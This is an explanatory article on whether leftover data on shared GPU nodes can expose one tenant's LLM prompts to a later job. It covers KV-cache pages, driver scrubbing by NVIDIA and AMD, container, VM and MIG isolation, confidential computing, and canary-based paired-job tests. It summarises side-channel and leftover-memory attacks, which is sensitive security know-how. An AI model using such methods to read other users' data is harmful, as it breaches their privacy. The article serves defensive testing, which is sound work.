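# Leftover data on shared GPUs: can a later inference job recover an earlier tenant's work?

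## What can an inference job leave behind on a GPU node?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of small calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now do most of the computation for running large language models. They are expensive and a single customer seldom keeps one busy, so operators often let several customers share the same hardware. A *tenant* is a customer or user whose data must stay separate from that of others on that hardware. A *GPU node* is a server with one or more GPUs, including its ordinary processor, memory and disks. An *inference job* runs a trained model on someone's prompt to produce an answer.

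When a program frees memory, the system may just mark the space as available, leaving the old bytes in place until something overwrites them. *Residual state* means any data or settings that remain on the node after the job that produced them has ended. The usual remedy is *scrubbing*, which means overwriting memory, normally with zeros, so that nobody can read the old contents. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey of attacks and defences, observe that ordinary processors generally enforce stricter memory isolation, while GPUs historically lacked such safeguards and were more exposed to leftover data.

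What a later tenant could recover depends on where the earlier job stored its data and how the two tenants share the node.

### The path of one prompt

Before any prompt arrives, the operator starts a model server, a program that loads a model and answers requests. The server reads the model's weights (the billions of numbers produced by training) from disk into host memory, the node's main memory. It then copies them over the PCIe link into *global memory*, the GPU's main memory. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of global memory. The weights stay there while the server runs.

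A prompt first enters host memory as plain text. In vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, one process receives the request and passes it to a second, which schedules it and allocates GPU memory for it, according to the hosting company Infomaniak. Along the way, the server splits the text into tokens, which are numbered words or word fragments, and copies the numbers to the GPU's global memory. The node therefore holds the prompt at least twice before the GPU has calculated anything, once as text and once as a list of integers that anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text.

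The GPU then runs many *kernels* in sequence. These are programs that run on the GPU, unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Each layer of the model uses one or more of them. A kernel reads weights and the previous layer's results from global memory, calculates, and writes new intermediate results, called activations, back to global memory. The data pass through caches on the way. The H100 examined in *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, has a 50 MB cache shared by the whole chip, and each of its many compute units has smaller private caches.

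Each compute unit also has *local memory*, a small, fast store that a group of threads shares. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a GPU flaw disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives 16 to 64 KB per unit as typical. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, with 84 units of 64 KB, has about 5 MB in total. Programmers use local memory for values that a kernel uses repeatedly, so in a language model it holds pieces of the weights and activations. Registers, which are closest to the arithmetic hardware, hold the few numbers that a single thread is working on.

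Here, "local memory" means the on-chip memory that NVIDIA calls "shared memory." NVIDIA uses "local memory" for a thread's private overflow space, which physically lies in global memory.

NVIDIA's programming guide *Writing SIMT Kernels* gives a lifetime for each kind of memory. Registers and on-chip memory last for one kernel, while global memory lasts until the program frees it or ends. These lifetimes define how long a running program can rely on its data, but don't specify whether the bytes are erased afterwards. On-chip data can also end up in global memory. If a kernel needs more registers than it has, it writes the surplus there. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPU also saves a program's state in global memory when it switches to another program. A fragment of a prompt that was first held in a register may therefore remain in global memory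 after its kernel ends.

The model's last layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one token. A kernel can return numbers to the host only through global memory, so the result also passes through it. The server turns the result into text in host memory and sends it to the user. If the operator keeps logs, the text may also end up on disk.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

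Inference has two stages. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass. In *decode*, it generates the answer token by token, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones through two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each attention layer computes for each token. If the server didn't store these keys and values, it would have to recompute all of them at every step, as Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) explain in *CacheSolidarity*. The *KV cache* stores them in global memory, and it is probably the most interesting thing there for anyone looking for leftover data.

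One reason is that KV entries last longer than most activations, which the next layer's results soon overwrite because the server reuses the same workspace. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes KV entries as written once per token and then read at every later step. They normally stay unchanged until the request is over.

The other reason is size. For a standard model,

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

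The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the separate key-value pairs that each layer keeps for a token, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, that makes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 131 MB for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The same prompt as English text would take about 4 KB, so the cache is some 30,000 times larger than the words it came from.

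It contains no readable words, however. To recover text from a piece of it, someone would need the model's weights, or at least a good guess at which model it was. That may not be much of an obstacle if the model is published. In the first layer of a model like Llama, a token's value depends only on that token, so the finder could in principle compute the value for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match.

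Other designs give quite different figures. Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes per token, and Singh puts a single sequence of 128,000 tokens at 42 GB. DeepSeek-V2 compresses keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, which comes to 69,120 bytes per token over 60 layers. That saving depends on the server software storing the compressed form. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal to use saved KV caches as a personal assistant's long-term memory, warns that storing the unpacked form takes about 8.9 times as much memory for the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some newer models keep a KV cache in only a minority of their layers. Qwen3.6-27B does so in 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), and uses 65,536 bytes per token. Its other 48 layers keep a fixed-size running state for each sequence, which the formula leaves out. That state also comes from the user's text, so a search for leftovers that covered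 only the KV cache would miss it. Across 15 designs, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates a roughly 160-fold range, from 1.9 to 305 GiB per million tokens.

Servers divide the cache into *KV pages*, fixed-size blocks that the server assigns to one request and later reuses for another. A page typically covers 16 tokens, which take up 2 MiB for Llama-3-8B. A 1,000-token prompt fills 62 pages and half of a 63rd. Correct software never reads the eight unused slots in that last page, but they still hold whatever the page's previous request wrote there, unless something has cleared them.

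How long a returned page keeps its old contents depends on traffic. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up about 16 GB of an 80 GB GPU, leaving room for at most about 490,000 tokens of cache. A busy server may fill that space in minutes or less, while on a quiet one an old prompt could stay in a free page for hours. Singh lists systems that move KV data to host memory or solid-state disks when the GPU's global memory runs short. Many servers also keep some pages on purpose, as a *prefix cache*, so that later prompts with the same beginning run faster.

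### How tenants come to share a node

Every program on an NVIDIA GPU runs in a context, roughly the equivalent of a process on an ordinary computer. The driver, NVIDIA's control software, allocates memory to the context and keeps a page table for it. Pavlidakis and colleagues state that a program in one context cannot access memory that a program in another context is using. An earlier tenant's data is at risk when the driver reassigns that tenant's physical memory to a later program without clearing the old contents.

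In the simplest arrangement, tenants take turns on a whole GPU, each with exclusive use of it for perhaps an hour or a month. The driver manages a job's memory while the job runs. At the changeover, whether anything happens beyond the program ending depends on the operator's procedures. On a rented bare-metal server, the tenant may install the driver, in which case the operator can't rely on it to clear leftover data. The next tenant can usually run any GPU code.

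When tenants use virtual machines, the hypervisor (the host software that runs them) can assign a whole GPU to one machine. This is called passthrough, and the driver inside the virtual machine manages the GPU's memory. When the machine shuts down, its driver stops too, so clearing the memory is left to the provider's host software, a GPU reset, or the next tenant's driver. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, several virtual machines take turns using one GPU, and software on the host controls how it is shared. NVIDIA lists up to ten such machines on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, each with its own address space. Tenants can run their own GPU code under either scheme.

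Containers are lighter packages that all run on the host's operating system, and they can share a GPU by time-slicing. One driver on the host serves them all and frees a program's memory when the program ends. Sources seem to disagree about how well this separates tenants. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for a popular container scheduler, warns that there is no memory isolation between the shares, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* repeats the warning. Pavlidakis and colleagues count time-sharing among the methods that do protect memory, because only one context is active at any moment. They probably mean different things. Each container's programs still get their own contexts, but no tenant has a reserved portion of global memory, and physical memory passes between tenants through a common pool. If the operator accepts tenants' own containers,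 the later tenant can run GPU code.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service goes further and lets several programs run at the same time under one server process. Two sets of findings count against using it for tenants who don't trust each other. Wang and Oswald write that it lacks the address-space isolation of true virtualization. Pavlidakis and colleagues say it provides memory protection, but found that one program's illegal access brought down the others.

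Hardware partitions are stricter. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, slices of the chip-wide cache and channels to global memory. The administrator sets the boundaries, and the driver manages memory within each instance. A tenant can run GPU code in its instance. MIG separates tenants in different instances, but not tenants who use the same instance one after the other. Operators can also combine MIG with time-slicing, which puts several tenants in one instance at once.

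In the last arrangement, one model server answers every user, and most people use it without thinking of it as sharing. All prompts go through a single program in a single context, and the server's own memory manager assigns and reclaims the KV pages. The program doesn't exit or return memory to the driver between requests, so any clearing the driver does when a program exits doesn't happen between users. Keeping their data separate therefore depends on the server's bookkeeping.

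Users of such a server can only send prompts, which matters as much as who manages the memory. A tenant who can run GPU code can request fresh memory and read what is in it. To exploit the flaw that Trail of Bits found, an attacker needed no special privileges beyond running ordinary GPU programs. The attacker whom Pennas and colleagues consider is a regular user who sends prompts and measures how quickly the answers begin. This attacker never reads memory and could see another customer's words only if the server mistakenly put them in an answer. Otherwise, the attacker can try to infer from response times whether the prefix cache already holds a certain text.

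### Leftovers and side channels

A *side channel* leaks information through timing, power or contention, without the attacker reading the data itself. Many side channels on GPUs work only while the victim's job is running. In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a spy program on the same GPU as a language model. They inferred attributes of users' queries from traces of cache activity, with an average success rate of 90.9%, and reconstructed the model's answers from address-translation timings, with a success rate of 87.3%. Side channels can also cross hardware partitions. Gu and colleagues timed memory loads in one MIG instance and could tell which language model was running in another and roughly how many tokens it was handling.

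Both of those attacks end when the victim stops, whereas an attacker can read leftover data long after the victim has finished. Scrubbing helps against leftovers but not against contention. Two cases fit this division less neatly. Timing a prefix cache is a side channel, but it works on stored data and doesn't need the victim to be present. The Trail of Bits attack reads leftover values, but only those of a single kernel, and the attacker has to fetch them from local memory while the victim's conversation is still going on.

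## What is cleared between two jobs, and what is not?

The boundary between one tenant's job and the next can range from a model server starting on another prompt to an operator cutting the power. At each of these events, different software and hardware clear different kinds of memory. Vendors describe the mechanisms in manuals, security bulletins, driver source code and, for one important NVIDIA mechanism, a reply on a user forum.

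### Clearing at release or at allocation

A driver can overwrite memory when a program releases it (scrubbing at release) or just before another program receives it (zeroing at allocation). With zeroing at allocation, the old data stays in memory until then. The next program finds zeros either way, so the difference matters only when something goes wrong.

When a job crashes, the driver normally keeps running because it is part of the operating system, so it reclaims the memory and can clear it as it would after a normal exit. The old data stay in memory if the clearing was left to the job's own shutdown code, which never ran, or if the driver, the virtual machine or the whole node also went down. Zeroing memory at allocation still protects the next program in these cases, because it doesn't depend on how the previous job ended.

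Zeroing memory when it is allocated has two weaknesses. The old data remain until the space is needed again, and whoever controls the driver at allocation also controls the zeroing. With GPU passthrough, that driver runs inside the next tenant's virtual machine, where a malicious tenant could install a modified version that skips the zeroing. A provider that rents out whole GPUs therefore has to clear them before handing them to the next tenant.

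### Inside a running server

Leftover data is least protected when a request ends, because the server process keeps running and the driver clears no memory. The server normally reuses KV cache pages without erasing them.

Frameworks do much the same. PyTorch, which many model servers use, obtains large blocks of global memory from the driver and divides them up itself. When the program no longer needs an array, PyTorch keeps the block for reuse, and a new uninitialised array placed there contains whatever the block last held.

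In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a programmer reported a delay when reallocating memory soon after freeing it. The program allocated 16 GB for a KV cache at every inference run. The first allocation took 20 to 30 milliseconds, but reallocating within about a tenth of a second of freeing the memory took 300 to 400 milliseconds. After a one-second pause, allocation was fast again. Robert Crovella, a moderator, replied that newer versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, scrub freed memory at some point before an allocation that would reuse it. Another participant complained that NVIDIA should not hide such information "deep in a slide deck". The pause had presumably given the scrub time to finish. The delay also disappeared when the programmer set CUDA's own memory pool to keep freed memory, because the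 driver then had nothing to scrub.

The faster setting also leaves old data in memory. That is reasonable when one process serves one customer, but a model server with many customers reuses its memory in the same way, and the driver can't distinguish one customer's data from another's.

Memory that a program freed and reused was not reliably cleared in the past either. In an older thread, *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, a CUDA 7.5 user filled a laptop GPU's memory, freed it and allocated it again within one program. The old values were still there on Linux, but on Windows 10 the memory contained zeros.

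### When a process exits: NVIDIA

When a process exits, its private pool disappears and the driver takes back all its global memory. The most detailed public account of what happens next is the part of the driver's source code that NVIDIA publishes. A revision with a 2022 copyright date contains a memory scrubber attached to the driver's page allocator. The driver puts pages on a work list, and the GPU's copy engine, a unit that moves data without occupying the compute units, overwrites them in the background. Other functions let the driver wait until the scrubber has finished with particular pages, or with enough pages for a request. The delays on the A10 fit this design, in which scrubbing starts when memory is released and an allocation that comes too early has to wait.

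This design still works after an ordinary program crash, but it has a weakness at shutdown. When the driver dismantles the scrubber, it waits a limited time for unfinished work, then logs an error and continues if the work isn't done. It reports only the finished pages to the allocator as scrubbed, but the others may still hold old data when the driver stops. What happens to that data then depends on the next driver to start, or on a reset.

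The driver also zeroes the host memory buffers it allocates for the GPU, but an administrator can switch this off. *NVreg_InitializeSystemMemoryAllocations and CUDA UVM Bus errors*, another old forum thread, reports that some of NVIDIA's sample programs crashed after users switched it off for efficiency. The thread describes the option as covering graphics memory, but its name refers to system memory, meaning host memory. On a shared host, switching off the zeroing would remove a protection for every tenant.

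All of this assumes that the driver gets the memory back. In *GPU Memory Not Released Causing OOM in Subsequent Jobs*, the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC), which runs shared machines for researchers, reported that some jobs ended without properly releasing their GPU memory, and later jobs on the same nodes ran out of space. OSC told users to check whether a new job's memory use started at a high value, and it deployed a health check to find affected nodes. It now lists the problem as resolved.

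OSC reported an availability problem, not a leak. The driver won't allocate memory it still counts as occupied, so a later job could not have read it through an ordinary allocation. But the case shows that the scheduler can mark a job as finished before the driver has recovered its memory. A scrub triggered by releasing memory won't have started by then. How the stuck memory gets cleared depends on whether someone frees it by killing a leftover process or by resetting the GPU.

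### When a process exits: AMD

AMD's Linux driver has a fuller public record because its developers discuss changes on open mailing lists. In one exchange, *GPU-side memory protection landscape* (Vetter, 2020), Alexander Monakov asked why developers didn't consider it a security problem to give a program uncleared memory used by another process. He had been pointed to an argument based on an older design, in which every graphics program authenticated to the same display server, so leaks among them seemed acceptable. Monakov called this argument weak. It might justify leaks on a desktop with one user, but not on a node with several tenants.

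AMD's GPU driver has a graphics path and a compute path. ROCm, AMD's software for AI and scientific computing, uses the compute path. In the patch note *drm/amdgpu*, Kuehling wrote that this path had wiped memory at release "for a long time". The patch extended the practice to all memory on GPUs with hardware error protection. Its stated aim was to keep markers for corrupted data from spreading between processes, not to protect privacy. Deucher later changed the graphics path to always request cleared memory at allocation, accepting slower allocations.

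AMD acknowledged in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, a security bulletin first published in February 2025, that insufficient clearing could let one process read another's leftover global memory. AMD lists the Linux driver as fixed from kernel 6.10 and its Instinct data-centre GPUs as unaffected. It also says it doesn't believe products using ROCm are affected.

To avoid wasting time clearing memory twice, the driver keeps a flag on each block to record whether it is clean. Vock (2025) found that this bookkeeping could fail. After a program received a clean block and wrote data into it, the flag still marked the block as clean, so the wiping routine skipped it at release. The next program could then be given the block with the earlier data still in it. Vock warned that this affected all buffers belonging to ordinary programs.

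Two other developers on the thread explained the fault somewhat differently. Arunpravin Paneer Selvam replied that the release step used a different routine, which always overwrites the block, and that the stale flag mattered only where the driver skipped that step. Christian König recalled suggesting a fuller scheme for tracking the flag, which nobody seemed to have implemented. They still agreed that dirty memory could be marked as clean. A revised patch marks a block as dirty whenever the driver skips the wipe, for instance because the machine is suspending.

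Michel Dänzer then asked why the driver should still wipe memory at release if it always clears it at allocation. König answered that the flag tells the driver which memory to wipe at release, and that the driver still didn't wipe "kernel allocations", the memory it uses for its own purposes, at that point.

That exception seems to have mattered a year later. On 28 May 2026 Red Hat (2026), a Linux vendor, logged a flaw in the compute path as CVE-2026-46229. According to the full notice, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, the compute path wiped memory at release but did not request clearing at allocation. Compute kernels could therefore read stale data from earlier use, including remnants of page tables (the driver's own address maps). The driver probably used some memory for page tables, didn't wipe it on release, and then gave it to a program without clearing it.

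The flaw caused crashes in AMD's library for communication between GPUs, which failed when certain fields held old values instead of zeros. The severity score in Mondoo's record rates the effect on availability as high and on confidentiality as none. That would make sense if the leftovers were mostly address maps and not customers' prompts, although the notice's description is broader than that. AMD's earlier statement about ROCm also needs qualifying, because wiping at release covered the memory that programs gave back but not every block that a program could later receive.

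### On-chip memory and AMD's cleaner shader

The mechanisms so far deal with global memory. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes AMD's separate remedy for local memory and registers. The driver lets only one process at a time use the compute and graphics hardware, and between processes it runs a *cleaner shader*, a small GPU program that clears local memory and general-purpose registers. On GPUs that support partitions, an administrator can enable this remedy for each partition separately. An administrator can also run the cleaner shader by hand, for example when a user logs out, and it finishes before any new task starts.

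AMD introduced this mode in response to LeftoverLocals, the Trail of Bits disclosure about local memory, and to a related finding about registers. According to AMD's bulletins on the two flaws, *GPU Memory Leaks* and *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, the mode is off by default and an administrator has to enable it. AMD expects it to reduce performance by an amount that depends mainly on how many processes would otherwise have run side by side. Developers submitted the isolation work for Linux 6.12, according to Phoronix's *AMD Graphics Driver Prepares For Per-Queue Resets & Process Isolation*. For its MI300X data-centre GPU, AMD lists a host driver update from May 2024 as the fix for leaks between virtual machines, and ROCm 6.2.4 as the fix for leaks within one machine.

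In May 2025 Linux kernel developers added an option to enforce isolation with the cleaner shader disabled. Under this option, processes still take turns, but nothing deliberately erases on-chip memory between them. An operator should therefore check the exact isolation setting.

The documentation lists local memory and registers as the cleaner's targets and doesn't mention global memory or data caches. In automatic mode, the cleaner runs between processes, so it doesn't clear anything between two customers' requests to the same model server.

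There is less evidence about NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits did not observe its flaw on the NVIDIA devices it tested, which suggests that something blocks the old values, but the test doesn't show what. Part of the explanation may be the switch between programs, when the GPU saves the outgoing program's state in global memory. Liu, Qiao and colleagues report in *Breaking the Tradeoff*, a study of GPU sharing that draws on NVIDIA's open driver, that this state includes registers and on-chip memory and that a switch typically takes tens of microseconds. Restoring the next program's state replaces the old on-chip data, but the driver then has to clear the save area as well as the earlier program's buffers.

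Pavlidakis and colleagues add that a switch invalidates the translation cache, which stores recent address lookups. This stops a program from using the previous program's address mappings, but it doesn't erase the data at those addresses. Data caches hold copies of lines from global memory, and a correctly ordered scrub should replace the cached copy along with the original. Neither NVIDIA's scrubber code nor AMD's isolation page presents cache erasure as a separate guarantee.

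### Containers, virtual machines and partitions

Replacing a container does little more to clear GPU memory than ending the process does, because the host's driver still manages that memory. Replacement normally also deletes the container's temporary files, unless the operator keeps them or has attached a shared disk.

With GPU passthrough, the guest's own driver can scrub GPU memory when the virtual machine shuts down normally, but not when the host kills it. Linux's standard passthrough module tries to reset the GPU when a virtual machine releases it, so whether any remaining data is cleared depends on what a reset does on that GPU model.

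With vGPU, host software still controls the GPU after a virtual machine shuts down. NVIDIA's driver source has a separate branch for scrubbing memory under vGPU, which uses a ring buffer to track progress. This shows that a scrubbing mechanism exists, but not when the old machine's memory becomes available to the next one.

A similar question arises for MIG partitions, which can pass to a new tenant without a full reset. MIG divides an A100's global memory into eight slices and assigns some of them to each GPU instance (NVIDIA, 2025, *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide*). If an administrator destroys an instance and creates another on the same slices, the new tenant receives the same physical memory. In principle, the published driver code covers this case, because when MIG is in use, the code looks up which GPU instance owns a pool of memory and builds the scrubber for that instance.

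An administrator can also split a GPU instance into several compute instances, which are less isolated from each other because they have their own compute units but share the parent's memory. Destroying a compute instance therefore doesn't release a separate region of global memory, so clearing depends on what the driver does when a process exits.

Sources disagree about whether changing a GPU's partitions involves a reset. AWS writes that changing the layout requires one, and Liu and colleagues write that resizing partitions typically requires a full reset and ends the running applications. NVIDIA's guide requires a reset to switch MIG mode on or off on an A100, but calls the management of instances after that "dynamic" and allows reconfiguration when they are idle. Part of the difference may be that AWS is describing a cluster tool that performs the reset itself. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance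 GPU)* describes a different tool, which creates and destroys partitions as workloads come and go, and warns that manual changes can conflict with the tool's records and make cleanup fail. An operator who wants a reset between tenants should therefore confirm that one takes place.

### Reloads, resets, reboots and power loss

Reloading the driver ends every GPU process and rebuilds the driver's records of memory, but it doesn't automatically erase the memory itself. Many data centres run NVIDIA GPUs in persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded while the GPU is idle, so a node may go weeks without a reload. On some GPUs, error correction can erase memory as a side effect of starting up.

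A GPU reset goes further because it restarts the device. PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and its host, offers several levels of reset. A function-level reset restarts one function of a device and leaves the rest of the machine running, while a bus reset affects everything on that branch of the connection. A reset returns control registers and firmware to their starting state, but the PCIe standard doesn't require a device to overwrite its attached memory, so whether that happens depends on the vendor. NVIDIA does specify overwriting memory for the H100 in confidential mode.

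Resetting the GPU after every job would be simpler than reasoning about each mechanism, but a reset needs administrator rights and ends everything running on the GPU, including other tenants' jobs. Pavlidakis and colleagues put the time for the reset needed for a new MIG layout at hundreds of milliseconds. That delay is trivial for someone who rents a GPU for a month, but not for a service that switches jobs every few seconds.

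Rebooting the node restarts the host's operating system and normally resets the GPU too. This alone doesn't prove that GPU memory was erased, because the memory chips may keep power throughout a warm reboot. Some startup code does scrub memory. Wang (2025), in *gpu*, proposed a scrubbing step for Nova, a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. When vGPU support requires a protected region of more than 256 MB, a small firmware program scrubs GPU memory before other firmware runs. According to the proposal, the GPU's firmware would otherwise hang while starting. Scrubbing memory so that the GPU starts correctly may also help privacy, but only in the configurations and memory regions that need it.

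Cutting the power erases registers, local memory and caches almost at once. Global memory and host memory need constant refreshing to hold data, so without power they lose their contents over seconds, or over minutes if someone cools the chips. An ordinary later tenant has no practical way to exploit that delay, but someone with physical access might.

Data on disks and in the GPU's small permanent stores survives even this. NVIDIA's driver keeps one set of memory-error counters that restarts with the driver and another that covers the GPU's lifetime. If an administrator turns on accounting, the driver also records each finished process's identifier, running time and peak memory use. It keeps each record until newer ones replace it, an administrator clears it or the driver unloads. These records contain no prompts, but they could give a later user with sufficient access a rough idea of how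 long an earlier job ran and how large its model was.

Settings can also remain after a tenant leaves. According to NVIDIA's guide, MIG mode on A100-generation GPUs stays on across reboots until someone changes it, much like the error-correction setting. The GPU's firmware is also kept in permanent storage, and a malicious change to it would matter more than any counter. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a start-up check that lets the GPU run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and hardware that prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. These measures protect the next tenant from altered firmware but don't erase anything.

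### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to keep a tenant's data secret even from the machine's operator. Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, support it when paired with CPUs that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each virtual machine has exclusive use of one or more whole GPUs.

Before the tenant's first calculation, the operator enables confidential mode, and the GPU's firmware applies the protections when the device starts. The driver inside the virtual machine then agrees a secret key with the GPU so that they can exchange encrypted messages. During the next step, *attestation*, the GPU supplies signed evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares this with reference values. CUDA programs can run only after that check succeeds. According to NVIDIA's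 operations guide, if someone withdraws the GPU's ready status after attestation, the driver fails to load until the whole virtual machine restarts.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the system cleans up the GPU's state before it dismantles the virtual machine, and that the encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine is dismantled or the GPU resets. Their description of the clean-up doesn't list registers, local memory and caches individually.

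The arrangement protects best when the normal clean-up doesn't happen. If the driver stops unexpectedly, the session keys are lost, and an H100 in confidential mode can't open a new session without a function-level reset. That reset scrubs GPU memory and returns registers and on-chip memory to a known state. After a crash, the next confidential tenant therefore can't simply be given a GPU that still holds the earlier tenant's data. The device itself enforces the reset, so the protection doesn't depend on the earlier tenant's software working correctly.

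Some GPU models still need their memory scrubbed after the encryption keys are destroyed. Destroying the keys makes encrypted copies useless, such as those in the staging buffers that carry data between host and GPU. But the H100 keeps its global memory unencrypted, because the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor and are hard to tap, so the old contents would remain readable there without a scrub. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has external memory chips, and NVIDIA states in its release notes that the GPU encrypts traffic to them in confidential mode.

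A valid attestation report shows that an approved GPU has started in the right mode, but it doesn't prove that the GPU's memory was erased. The report's evidence consists of hashes of firmware and selected registers, because hashing all of the memory and predicting the correct hash would be impractical. The tenant must therefore trust NVIDIA's hardware and firmware to perform the scrub that the mode requires. The mode also doesn't separate customers who share one model server inside a single confidential virtual machine.

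### Clearing by event

"Not specified" in the table means that the vendor material discussed above gives no general guarantee.

| Event | Global memory | Local memory and registers | Caches | Persistent records and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request ends in a running server | Old data stay until later work overwrites them | No deliberate clearing; later kernels overwrite | Later work gradually replaces old entries | Any server logs remain |
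| Framework reuses memory in one process | No clearing unless the program asks for it | No deliberate clearing | Later work gradually replaces old entries | No change |
| Process exits | NVIDIA's driver scrubs before reuse. AMD's wipes at release; the 2026 fix adds clearing at allocation for compute programs | AMD's cleaner shader clears both if an administrator enables it; NVIDIA: not specified | NVIDIA GPUs discard address translations at a context switch; data caches not specified | Error counters and any accounting records remain |
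| Container replaced | Same as process exit | Same as process exit | Same as process exit | Host records remain |
| Virtual machine replaced | Depends on the guest's driver, the host software or a reset | AMD offers host driver updates for some models; otherwise depends on a reset | Not specified | GPU settings and lifetime counters remain |
| Driver reloaded | NVIDIA's driver waits for pending scrubs, up to a time limit | Not specified | Not specified | Accounting records and short-term error counters go; lifetime counters remain |
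| GPU reset | An H100 in confidential mode scrubs it; otherwise depends on the model | An H100 in confidential mode resets both; otherwise not specified | Not specified separately | Stored firmware, lifetime counters and some mode settings remain |
| Node rebooted | May survive if the chips keep power and nothing scrubs them | Depends on the GPU reset | Depends on the GPU reset | Same as GPU reset; files on disk also remain |
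| Power cut | Fades over seconds, or minutes if cold | Lost almost at once | Lost almost at once | Stored firmware, lifetime counters, saved settings and disks remain |

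## How do pairs of jobs test for leftover data?

Where a vendor doesn't guarantee that leftover data is cleared, a tester can run a *paired-job test*, in which one job leaves a known marker on the node and a second job then searches for it. Researchers have run such tests on GPUs since at least 2013. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version by Di Pietro and colleagues. One process filled arrays in global memory and ended. A second process then allocated arrays of the same size and copied out their contents without first writing to them.

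### Running one pair

The marker is a *canary*, a random string planted in one job's data so that any later appearance can be traced to that job. (In memory protection the word has an older meaning: a value next to a function's return address that reveals when something has overwritten the area.) A test of global memory goes like this:

1. The tester generates a fresh canary, records which job will carry it, and checks that it isn't already present in the memory under test.
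2. Job A writes the canary to that memory, reads it back to confirm that it arrived, and ends.
3. One boundary event follows, such as a process exit, a new virtual machine or a GPU reset.
4. Job B obtains memory, leaves it uninitialised and copies out whatever it contains.
5. The tester searches the copy for the canary.

In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues ran a program called "taint", then one of five events, ranging from a change of user to a hard reboot, and then a program called "search". Testing the events separately matters because a reboot, for example, also reloads the driver and normally resets the GPU, so testing only the reboot won't show which of these cleared the memory.

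Searching the copy on another machine is safer, because job B would have to hold the canary to look for it. A program that scans a node's memory for a string may well find the one it holds.

Job B can also examine only the memory that the driver gives it. In Di Pietro's test, the second process had to allocate as much memory as the first had released. Even trying to allocate all the memory may leave some out. Maurice and colleagues wrote a cleaning program that overwrote as much GPU memory as it could allocate, then found old data in a part it had missed. A search that relies on allocation can miss data in the same way. If job B examines 60 GB of an 80 GB GPU and job A left a single small canary at a random place, B will miss it a quarter of the time even if nothing has cleared it. Job A should therefore fill most of the memory with numbered copies of the canary, which also lets the tester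 see which regions survived.

### Why the canary should be random

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, use a version-4 UUID, a standard identifier with 122 random bits, and generate a new one for every request. There are 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36, possible values. An 80 GB memory has about 8 × 10^10 positions at which a string could start, so it can contain at most that many different strings of the right length. Whatever the memory holds, the chance that a newly drawn canary is already among them is at most

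8 × 10^10 / 5.3 × 10^36 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−26.

Over 300 pairs, the total chance of an accidental match is still below 10^−23. A tester can also accept fragments of the canary, which is useful when later work has overwritten part of it. A fragment with 64 random bits would appear by chance in 80 GB about four times in a billion searches. A readable marker such as "secret test string" offers no such assurance, because it could come from source code, a log or the model's training data.

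Each pair needs its own canary because an old one may survive longer than the tester expects. If the canary from pair 12 turns up in pair 15, the tester can tell from the records that it survived four boundary events rather than one. If the canary were reused, the tester would wrongly attribute it to the latest job.

### Controls

In one control run, the tester omits job A and searches for a canary that no job has written. A hit means the test is faulty, perhaps because the search program put the canary there. In another control run, job A writes a different canary. If job B's copy contains either canary, it should be the new one. If the old one appears, it came from an earlier run or from the testing tools.

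These controls catch false alarms, but they don't show whether the search can find leftover data at all. To check that, the tester needs a case in which leftovers almost certainly exist. Memory reused inside one PyTorch process is suitable because PyTorch doesn't clear it. If the search misses a canary there, failing to find one after a process exits is very little evidence that the memory was cleared.

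A tester may also want to know whether a setting such as scrubbing affects leakage. To compare runs with different settings, Ibrahim and colleagues keep the hardware, software versions and model files fixed and apply McNemar's test to the paired yes-or-no results. The test counts only the pairs whose two results differ. Suppose a tester runs 100 matched trials with scrubbing on and off, and 12 leak only when it is off while one leaks only when it is on. If scrubbing made no difference, each of those 13 trials would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time.

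### Checking that both jobs used the same GPU

If job B ran on a different GPU from job A, its failure to find the canary is not evidence that the memory was cleared. Maurice and colleagues could not guarantee that they would get the same physical machine back after giving up a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, so they recorded no result for that case.

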